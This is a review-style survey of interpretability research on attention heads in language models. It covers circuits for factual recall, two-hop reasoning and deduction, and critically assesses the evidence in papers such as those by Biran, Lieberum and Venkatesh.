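The other evidence is also suggestive. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that about 25% of the attention units their method learned were spread over several of the model's heads.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give a more direct case in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They broke the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces that can span all the heads in a layer. In one layer, a single query piece and a single key piece cause most of the heads to attend to recent tokens. Removing that query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The heads seem to read different parts of the residual stream, perhaps because together they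 can copy more than one head could, though Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence for this weak.

That computation is clearly spread across heads, but one of them gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token and is easy to recognise on its own. Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any individual head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together, so this probably isn't an example. The model is also very small by current standards.

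### Functions with many dimensions

Even a head with a single function may be hard to describe. A feature learned from an MLP block responds to one direction and writes one direction, whereas a head's QK circuit can compare queries and keys along all their dimensions at once (128 in Llama 3.1 8B). Luger and colleagues hope that most functions need only two to six dimensions, but some may need nearly all of them, and researchers have little experience interpreting functions like that.

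Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, measured the number for a few functions. They collect queries $q$ and keys $k$ from cases where a concept matches and cases where it doesn't, keeping other things as constant as they can, and subtract the averages:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

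The size of the function is the number of dimensions needed to capture nearly all of $\Delta C$. In heads of Llama 3.1 8B that pick items of a requested category out of a list, each category, such as fruits or animals, needed one dimension. In another task, the model was given prompts with nine objects in nine lettered boxes and had to name the box that held a particular object, such as the jam. Some heads found the box partly by its place in the order, which usually took two or three dimensions, and partly by the object's identity, which took nine or ten.

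Swapping both parts between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from the right box to the wrong one, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. These functions therefore take up much less than the head's full capacity. But the method finds only concepts that researchers define in advance, and some of the attention scores remained unexplained, so Lee and colleagues cannot tell from these experiments what else the heads do.

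Another difficulty is that all positions compete in the softmax, so a head can follow the rule "attend to A if there is one, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher. In a made-up example where A scores 8, B scores 5 and ten other tokens score 0, B gets about 5% of the attention. If A is missing, B gets about 94%. B's own score is the same in both cases, so a QK attribution for B would be identical too.

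Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they don't know how often heads use such rules. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at the competing positions but have to look through them by hand. Franco and colleagues' ACC++ method does trace the attention weight after the softmax, but they have so far tested it only on small models.

### Attempts to break attention into simpler units

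Since heads may be the wrong units, researchers have tried to learn better ones. The simplest method trains a sparse autoencoder to break an attention layer's output into features. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) described each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small using the ten features most closely tied to it. The paper warns that a head with several roles may seem to have only one, because features for the most prominent role can fill the list, and that this approach misses functions shared between heads. The features also describe only the layer's output and don't explain why its heads attended where they did.

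Jermyn and colleagues developed multi-token transcoders, which model how information moves between positions. Each learned feature reads information from one position, moves it using a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes it at another. This shows both where the information came from and where it went. One feature, for example, attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. But the method takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain them.

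Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns new attention patterns. He et al. used it to replace the 32 heads in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 smaller ones, only 128 of which are active at a time. Each small head writes in a single direction. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 matches all three.

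The small heads are not fully independent, however, because each group of 128 shares one QK circuit as large as the original head's. When He and colleagues made the QK circuits smaller, accuracy dropped. Most of the small heads were inactive. Lorsa also treats each layer separately, and early attempts failed to find small heads that work together across layers, as the two heads in an induction circuit do.

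All three methods allow each unit to write in only one direction. This can separate the jobs of a polysemantic head, but it also splits single functions across several units. For example, an induction head can copy almost any word, but Lorsa splits this copying into separate units for "you", last names and abbreviations. Luger and colleagues think it may be better to treat such a function as one behaviour.

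Attempts to simplify the QK side in the same way have not worked well. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from one-dimensional pairs of query and key features, but could not match the patterns closely with a reasonably small number of pairs. They suspect the design is at fault, not just the training. This fits what He and colleagues found when they reduced the size of their QK circuits.

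Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. On average, it then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs to account for 90% of the attention's contribution to a link between features. The resulting maps are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work as the original did.

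### Models whose heads anyone can browse

In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of language models. The models range from small ones such as Qwen 3.5 0.8B to Gemma 3 27B, and users can download the data. Neuronpedia also has pages for every head in Llama 3.3 70B, and users can search for heads that score highly on measures such as induction. Anthropic's own demonstration covers only some of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

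Anthropic's *headvis* code calculates these measures from attention scores and weights alone. To break a score down into pairs of features, users have to supply a separately trained sparse dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder.

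## Circuits for recalling a fact and for joining two facts

A model needs one fact to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" but two to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The second prompt never names Texas, the state that connects the two facts. Attention heads are important in both tasks, but other parts of the model are also involved.

### Recalling one fact

In the standard three-step account of factual recall, MLP blocks add information about the subject to its vector, information about the relation moves to the last position, and attention heads there extract the answer.

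Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, provided much of the early evidence for the MLP step. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". They added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored one internal vector at a time. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

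Meng and colleagues then froze the MLP outputs at the subject in their corrupted state and repeated the test. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that those vectors affect the answer through the MLP blocks above them. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not have a similar effect. They later changed individual facts by editing the weights of a single MLP block.

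*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* reached a similar conclusion in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J without adding noise, which can push a model into unnatural states. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35–45%, but in earlier layers, which is why the paper's account has the last position receive information about the relation before it extracts the answer.

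In the same experiments, the subject's vector was converted into token scores to see what it contained. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Switching off ten early MLP blocks in a row reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

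Attention blocks extracted the answer more often than MLP blocks did. In 68.2% of queries to GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block's output at the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were not just copying the subject's most prominent attribute.

Attention heads can store facts as well as fetch them from MLP blocks. In about 30% of the GPT-2 XL cases where attention extracted the answer, a single head's weights already linked the subject to the answer. Across these cases, the links were spread over 150 heads.

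The balance between attention and MLP layers also differs between models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found much the same structure in GPT-J as in GPT-2 XL, except that the earliest attention layers also had a strong effect at the last subject token, probably because they help the model recognise names that span several tokens. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP blocks are important in GPT-based models but found that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on attention. An attention circuit may therefore cover more of factual recall in one model family than in another. In the GPT models, a map of the attention heads alone would show which heads read from "Tower" but leave out most of the computation that made "Paris" available there.

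### Several weak contributions

The three-step account suggests that heads select exactly the fact the prompt asks for. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less tidy process in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component directly adds to a token's score. Because a head's output is a sum over the positions it reads from, they could split its contribution by position. Leaving out a rescaling factor, the amount that a head at the last position $i$ adds to the score of token $t$ by reading from position $j$ is

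$$c_{j \to t} = A_{ij}\, w_t^\top W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $w_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for that token. Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read mostly from the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. One raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads read mostly from the relation and raise many answers of the right type, such as countries in general, with little regard to the subject.
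- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLP blocks at the last position also raise many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

A head counts as a subject head for a given relation if, on average, it adds more than ten times as much to the right answer's score from the subject as from the relation. For relation heads the ratio is reversed, and all other heads are mixed.

An invented example shows how such imprecise contributions can still give the right answer. Suppose a model is asked which country the Colosseum is in. Subject heads add 3 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 3 to the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and "France". Each group alone leaves a tie, but together they give "Italy" a score of 6 and the others 3. If these were the only four tokens, softmax would give "Italy" a probability of 87%.

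A circuit map can miss the relation heads in this example if researchers measure the score for "Italy" minus the score for "Spain", because these heads add 3 to both scores and leave the difference unchanged. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, which explains how the model chooses between two names but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

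The evidence comes mainly from one model and a small, hand-written set of prompts. Direct logit attribution also misses indirect effects, including how early MLP blocks process the subject. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the division may be less clear in those models.

### From Dallas to Austin

A two-hop question requires joining two facts. In the Dallas example, the first hop goes from Dallas to Texas, called the bridge entity, and the second goes from Texas to Austin. If the model answers immediately, without writing "Texas" first, any reasoning must happen within a single forward pass, and researchers call it latent.

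A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both hops. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that a model can answer correctly because the subject and the answer often appear together in its training data. Text about Dallas, for example, probably mentions Austin often.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They sorted the features into groups by hand. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features lead the model to answer "Austin".

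They then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but largely didn't affect the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but not those for Texas. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. Their method of intervening guarantees some of the effects on other features, so they put more weight on changes in the model's answer.

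In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from a version of the prompt that said Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, since the prompt still said Dallas. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new features represented a place that isn't a US state.

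Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes both hops, but that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside them. They present the example as proof that two-hop reasoning occurs, not as a measure of how often it does. The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but it doesn't show that the model would fail without that route. The graph is also not a full attention circuit, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

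### How often larger models take both hops

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both hops in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced the song with another, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the original song had given a higher log probability. If the model ignored the song, this would happen about half the time. At the best layer, it happened in 71% of prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model, 72% for the 13-billion and 78% for the 70-billion.

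For the second hop, they asked whether thinking more strongly of Stevie Wonder, so to speak, would help the model find his mother. Write $x$ for the vector at the end of the description, $R$ for the bridge entity's score, and $C$ for how closely the model's predictions match those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They moved $x$ very slightly in the direction that raises $R$ fastest and calculated the effect on $C$:

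$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, C(x + \alpha \nabla_x R)\Big|_{\alpha = 0} = \nabla_x C \cdot \nabla_x R$$

A positive value counts as a success, and chance alone would again produce one about half the time. The success rates at the best layer were 64%, 65% and 61%, from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it. The test measures only the direction of a tiny change, so some successes may reflect negligible effects.

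The 7-billion-parameter model passed both tests on 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But it passed one test on 71% of prompts and the other on 64%, so it would pass both about 45% of the time even if the results were unrelated. The 46% is therefore little evidence that the two hops are linked. Results also varied greatly between kinds of question. The 70-billion-parameter model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 kinds. Yang and colleagues suggest that their figures may understate two-hop reasoning, because they followed only one possible route through the model.

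### When the first hop comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced the order of the hops in six models, the largest being the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leads through John Lennon to Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped prompts that a model could answer with part of the first hop missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared prompts that the model answered correctly with prompts that it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately.

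They read the vectors with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector from one prompt into another and has the model generate text describing what the vector encodes. Their second prompt listed names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ended with a placeholder. If the generated text described John Lennon after they inserted a vector at the placeholder, they counted that vector as encoding him.

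When the 70-billion-parameter model answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in 63% of cases, first at layer 27 of 80 on average. The answer appeared at the last position in 86% of cases, first at layer 31 on average. To test whether information moved between these positions, Biran and colleagues blocked attention between them in seven neighbouring layers at a time and also read the vectors at the last position. In 90% of cases, at least one method detected the transfer.

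Attention carries the result to the last position, but MLP blocks seem to do more to produce the final word. In the 70-billion-parameter model, an MLP block's output at the last position ranked the predicted token first in 48% of right answers, compared with 22% for attention. In single-fact experiments on GPT-2 XL, attention did this more often than MLP blocks.

This sequence suggests why some failures occur. If the model identifies John Lennon only in a late layer, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife, even if earlier layers do. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the rest of the model again, which gave the model a second pass through layers it had already used. They counted a failure as corrected if any combination of source and target layer produced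 the right answer.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first appears, right answers | Bridge entity first appears, failures | Failures corrected by back-patching the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | layer 7.7 | layer 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | layer 27.1 | layer 29.2 | 58% |
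| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | layer 5.4 | layer 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | layer 5.0 | layer 6.3 | 62% |

Back-patching at the end of the first hop instead corrected between 32% and 66% of failures. These results show that the models often had what they needed to answer correctly but didn't use it in the right order. The percentages are probably higher than the share of failures caused by a late first hop. An 80-layer model has 3,160 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some corrections could be due to chance. The bridge entity also appeared later in failures in only four of the six models, and in one of those, Llama 2 7B, the difference was only 0.2 layers. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier.

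### Longer chains and newer results

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also answer longer questions one hop after another, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. They also used Patchscopes, and kept only the questions for which the model had answered both the whole question and each step correctly.

In two-hop questions, the entities appeared in the expected order. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. In four-hop questions, the order reversed, with the final answer appearing at the last position at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity appearing at the subject at layer 5.6. A strict chain can't produce this order, because it needs the first bridge entity before it can reach the answer. The unfiltered averages for GPT-J did not show this reversal, though GPT-J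 answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly, compared with 275 for Llama 3 8B.

Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP blocks recall many possible answers at several positions at once, and that later attention layers select among them. An early guess can then influence the final choice, and their interventions suggest that this effect is stronger in weaker models and longer questions. Weak contributions add up in a similar way when a model recalls a single fact. This makes shortcuts harder to separate from reasoning, since a guess and a chain of facts may both contribute to the answer. But reading an answer from an early vector doesn't show how much it affects the model's output.

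Other recent work casts doubt on whether models can reliably do two-hop reasoning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier research and describes failures that vary across subjects and settings. It notes that higher layers often don't use a bridge entity even when the model has retrieved it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) removed the need to recall stored facts by putting them in the prompt. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, said which of them shared a birth year with each of three other people, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years. Most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added. Smaller models did no better than guessing.

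There is good evidence that some models take both hops on some questions, and that the route through the bridge entity can determine the answer. There is much less evidence for a general circuit that joins any two facts a model knows. The findings may be out of date for the strongest models, since the most recent commercial model traced here is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

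### Does reasoning use different heads from recall?

If recall and reasoning used separate heads, researchers could tell which one a model was doing by checking which heads were active. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) claim to have found partly separate circuits. They used 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, taken from linguistics olympiad puzzles and generated questions about countries, capitals and continents. They recorded activity at the last token of each prompt and looked for components that behaved differently on the two sets.

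They classified 583 attention heads, or 74% of the total, as consistently specialised. Of these, 239 favoured recall, 219 favoured reasoning and 125 were mixed. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. Disabling random components lowered accuracy by about 2% on either task.

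Separate circuits should produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. With only 30 prompts of each kind, a drop of 15% is at most four or five questions. Fartale and colleagues also disabled layers, heads and MLP neurons together, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads were responsible. Most of each ability also remained, so the components they found can't be all of either circuit.

The recall and reasoning prompts differ in more than the kind of thinking they require. One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" Its reasoning counterpart contains two facts, that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, followed by a question about which continent Paris is in. Heads could respond differently to the second prompt because it is longer or because it contains the necessary facts. A model could also answer it from memory, without joining the two facts.

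The paper's abstract reports that recall happens in early and middle layers and reasoning in deeper ones, consistently across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families. But the experimental setup lists only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral for future work. The claim about layers is also doubtful, because in the cross-validated results layers 1, 2 and 18 specialised in reasoning, while the recall layers ranged from 3 to 25. Even if the result holds for this model, it may not hold for others, since there is evidence that Qwen models rely more on attention for recall than GPT-based models do.

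The circuits for recalling a fact and for joining two facts are unlikely to be completely separate, because each hop in a two-fact question requires recalling a fact. Biran and colleagues hypothesized that a model uses the same mechanism to extract both facts, and their back-patching results fit this hypothesis. Sending a vector back through earlier layers often produced the missing answer, so at least some of the layers that can resolve the first hop seem able to help with the second.

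## Circuits for deduction and written reasoning in larger models

To answer a two-hop question, a model must recall facts as well as combine them, which makes it hard to tell which heads do the reasoning. Researchers studying larger models usually avoid this problem by putting the facts in the prompt or leaving the recall step out of their analysis.

### Picking a letter in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Each prompt lists four answers labelled (A) to (D) and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The model has to work out which answer is right and then find its letter. The researchers studied only the second step, so their analysis doesn't cover how the model recalls the right answer.

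Smaller models fail at this step. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, but got 32% when scored on the answer text. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% on letters and 65% on text. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the step is hard.

Using 128 prompts, the researchers measured how much each component directly adds to the right letter's score, compared with the average for the four letters. Together, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 components with those from a prompt with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. The 32 heads are 0.6% of the model's 5,120 heads, but they form only the last stage of the circuit.

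Correct-letter heads attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's score. A label comes before its answer, and heads can't attend to later tokens, so the vector at "(B)" can't contain anything about the text of answer B. Information about which answer is right must therefore reach the correct-letter heads from elsewhere. Other heads, chiefly one in layer 24, attend from the last token to the text of the right answer and feed the queries of the correct-letter heads. Lieberum and colleagues did not test every link in this account.

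The researchers then tried to find out what the correct-letter heads match on. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective on these questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list", so that the query might represent the second item and match the key at "B". If so, the choice of labels shouldn't matter. But when they replaced A to D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the model's prediction error) they should have. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

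Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use both fairly general information about list position and something specific to the letters A to D. They can't predict what the heads would do with labels like 1, 2, C and D. They also can't satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects have much smaller total effects. The name "correct-letter head" may also be too narrow, as a similar label was for the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

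### Four steps of deduction

*A Implies B* puts all the facts in the prompt. One of its problems gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts, "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true". The model must then give the truth value of C. Worked examples at the start of the prompt show the model how to answer. Here it should write "A is true", then the rule, then the conclusion.

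They studied the first token of the answer, "A", because the model has to find the relevant rule and the relevant fact before it can write it. If the question asks about E instead of C, the first token should be "D". Patching between these two prompts revealed four families of heads in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters:

1. Four rule-locating heads work at the "C" in the question and attend to the rule that ends in "C". The main one puts over 85% of its attention on the "C" in that rule. The vector at the question's "C" now contains information about the rule.
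2. Three mover heads work at the last token of the prompt, a colon. They attend back to the question's "C" and copy the information about the rule to the colon.
3. Four fact-processing heads attend from the colon to the facts. One puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence with the right fact, here "A is true".
4. Two decision heads attend from the colon to the token "A" itself and raise its score.

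(The percentages leave out attention to the worked examples.)

Some of the evidence for these roles comes from patching the parts of a head separately. For the main mover head, only a change in the values affected the answer, so it attends to the same place whatever the question and copies what is there. Another experiment swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. Patching in keys from the swapped prompt made the rule-locating heads attend to the wrong place, as expected if they search for the rule.

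To test the whole circuit, the researchers ran the model normally but froze every head outside the circuit at its value for the other question, from the question's variable onwards. With only the 13 circuit heads left unfrozen, the model kept 94% of its normal logit difference. With every head frozen, the figure was −100%, so the model preferred the other answer just as strongly. The figure was −97% when only the rule-locating heads were removed from the circuit, −40% without the movers, 17% without the fact-processing heads and −111% without the decision heads, so the circuit needs all four families. A similar circuit in Mistral-7B kept 98%.

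This is a strong result for a model of this size, but it doesn't cover the whole computation. The researchers let the MLP blocks run freely throughout. They also describe the models as "lazy", meaning that the models do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question, but patching between the two prompts can't reveal any earlier work because the prompts are identical up to the question's variable. When the researchers instead changed which facts were true and kept the question the same, two heads outside the circuit, in layers 23 and 27, also appeared to matter.

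The analysis of Gemma-2-27B was less thorough because of the computation required. The model had the same four families of heads, plus heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Some of its fact-processing heads also affected the answer directly, bypassing the decision heads. The extra heads may have little to do with model size, however, because the larger model had a harder task that included both "and" and "or", while the smaller models were tested only on "or".

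### Abstract rules in a 70-billion-parameter model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on patterns made from random tokens, so that associations between words could not help it. They gave the model two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. In the ABA pattern, the last item repeats the first, as in "lamp river lamp", "stone cloud stone", "horse glass …", where the answer is "horse". In the ABB pattern, the last item repeats the second. The model was right 95% of the time.

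They propose that the model solves the task in three stages:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third item of each example to the earlier item that matches it. They copy mainly where that item stands in the example, so "lamp" and "stone" both end up marked as repeats of a first item.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to these marked items and predict that the next item will also repeat the first.
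- In late layers, retrieval heads attend to the first item of the unfinished example and copy it, giving "horse".

In the causal test, the second prompt follows the ABB pattern with the same words: "river lamp lamp", "cloud stone stone", "glass horse …". The answer is again "horse". If a head carries only the word "horse", moving its output from the second prompt to the first should change nothing. If it carries the rule "repeat the second item", the model should now answer "glass". Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far this patch moved the logits from "horse" towards "glass". They found relatively few heads with large effects, in the places and layers they expected. To find the retrieval heads, they used pairs of prompts that kept the rule and swapped the last two words.

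Switching off the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. In the control experiment, this happened only after almost all the heads were switched off. But the control heads were the lowest-scoring ones in the same layers, which were unlikely to matter much, so randomly chosen heads would have been a tougher comparison.

Yang and colleagues also call the heads sufficient, by which they mean that patching them changes the answer as predicted. *A Implies B* used a stricter test, in which the chosen heads had to produce the answer while the other heads were frozen.

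The "symbols" in this account are approximate, because the outputs of the first two types of head still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might be why models reason better about some subjects than others.

Scores for the symbolic induction heads had a correlation of only 0.13 with scores for the usual induction heads, so the two are different. The correlation was 0.82 with scores for the heads already known to produce function vectors, which represent a task that the model infers from examples, so two experiments had given the same heads different names. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) has since reported three heads in the first layer of a separate model that behave like symbol abstraction heads.

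### Strategies instead of circuits

Chen, Yan and Pan (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, question whether lists of heads are useful. They argue that several circuits may do the same job, so removing one may only shift the work to another, and that a circuit found in one model often doesn't carry over to the next. They instead looked for general strategies in Qwen3-8B and repeated their main experiments in Qwen3-14B.

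Their prompts cover 11 kinds of logical rule, applied in one or two steps. An example is "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", where ¬ means "not" and the answer is "True". Changing B to "True" makes the answer "False". When they patched between these two prompts, the effect was strongest at B's truth value in early layers, then at the closing bracket in later layers, and finally at the last "is". Information seems to collect at the end of each segment before moving on.

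Chen and colleagues also switched off MLP blocks at different positions. This had the most effect at the facts in layers 0 to 8 and at the logical expression in layers 10 to 16, while the final token mattered mostly in later layers. The facts continued to affect the answer deep into the network, which they take as a sign that the model returns to the facts repeatedly. They also identified attention heads that divide the input into segments, pass information along and retrieve facts.

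These patterns are more likely to hold across models than a list of heads, but they also explain less. Many different algorithms could process the facts, the expression and the answer in roughly this order. Chen and colleagues kept only the 224 of 370 examples in which Qwen3-8B answered both versions correctly. Each version has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would pass this filter a quarter of the time, and some of the examples they kept may involve no reasoning.

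### Does size or architecture matter more?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that how hard a model's circuits are to map depends more on the design of its attention layers, particularly whether it uses grouped-query attention, than on its number of parameters. Researchers have generally expected circuits to become harder to map as models grow.

In grouped-query attention, groups of heads share their keys and values, as they do in Llama 3. In standard attention, each head has its own. If a layer has $h$ heads and $n_{\text{kv}}$ sets of keys and values, each set serves $r = h / n_{\text{kv}}$ heads, and head $i$ (counting from 0) computes

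$$\text{head}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i\, K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

The brackets round $i/r$ down to a whole number. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, $h = 64$ and $n_{\text{kv}} = 8$, so heads 0 to 7 share one set, heads 8 to 15 share the next, and so on. Heads in a group can attend to different tokens, but those that attend to the same token read the same value vector from it.

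Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. For each of three tasks, he counted how many heads he had to switch off, one after another, to cause 80% of the possible damage. The factual recall figures use only questions that every model in the family could answer.

| Model | Attention | Name completion | Induction | Factual recall |
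|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | standard | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M could not do the induction task to begin with.)

The large difference between the families may not be a difference between circuits. Removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5-7B affects seven heads at once, whereas removing one head in Pythia affects only that head. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is also in the first attention layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt and can't yet have recalled a fact. Removing something that all later layers depend on would damage almost any task. The control experiments switched off heads in other layers,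 so they don't rule out this kind of general damage.

The results also have some inconsistencies. For example, the table gives one ablation for Qwen2.5-0.5B on factual recall, but the text gives eight. The two model families also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

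No such comparison exists at 70 billion parameters, and the largest model in the study has 7 billion. Other models with grouped-query attention don't clearly support the claim that it concentrates circuits in one or two heads. Gemma-2-9B uses it, and its deduction circuit still needed four families of heads. Mistral-7B uses it too, and *A Implies B* reports that patching a single head in that model could have little effect because other heads in its group preserved the answer. The paper identified some of the relevant heads in layer 9 only by patching four at a time. The groups in Llama 3 70B are twice as large, so testing heads one by one could miss even more of the relevant ones.

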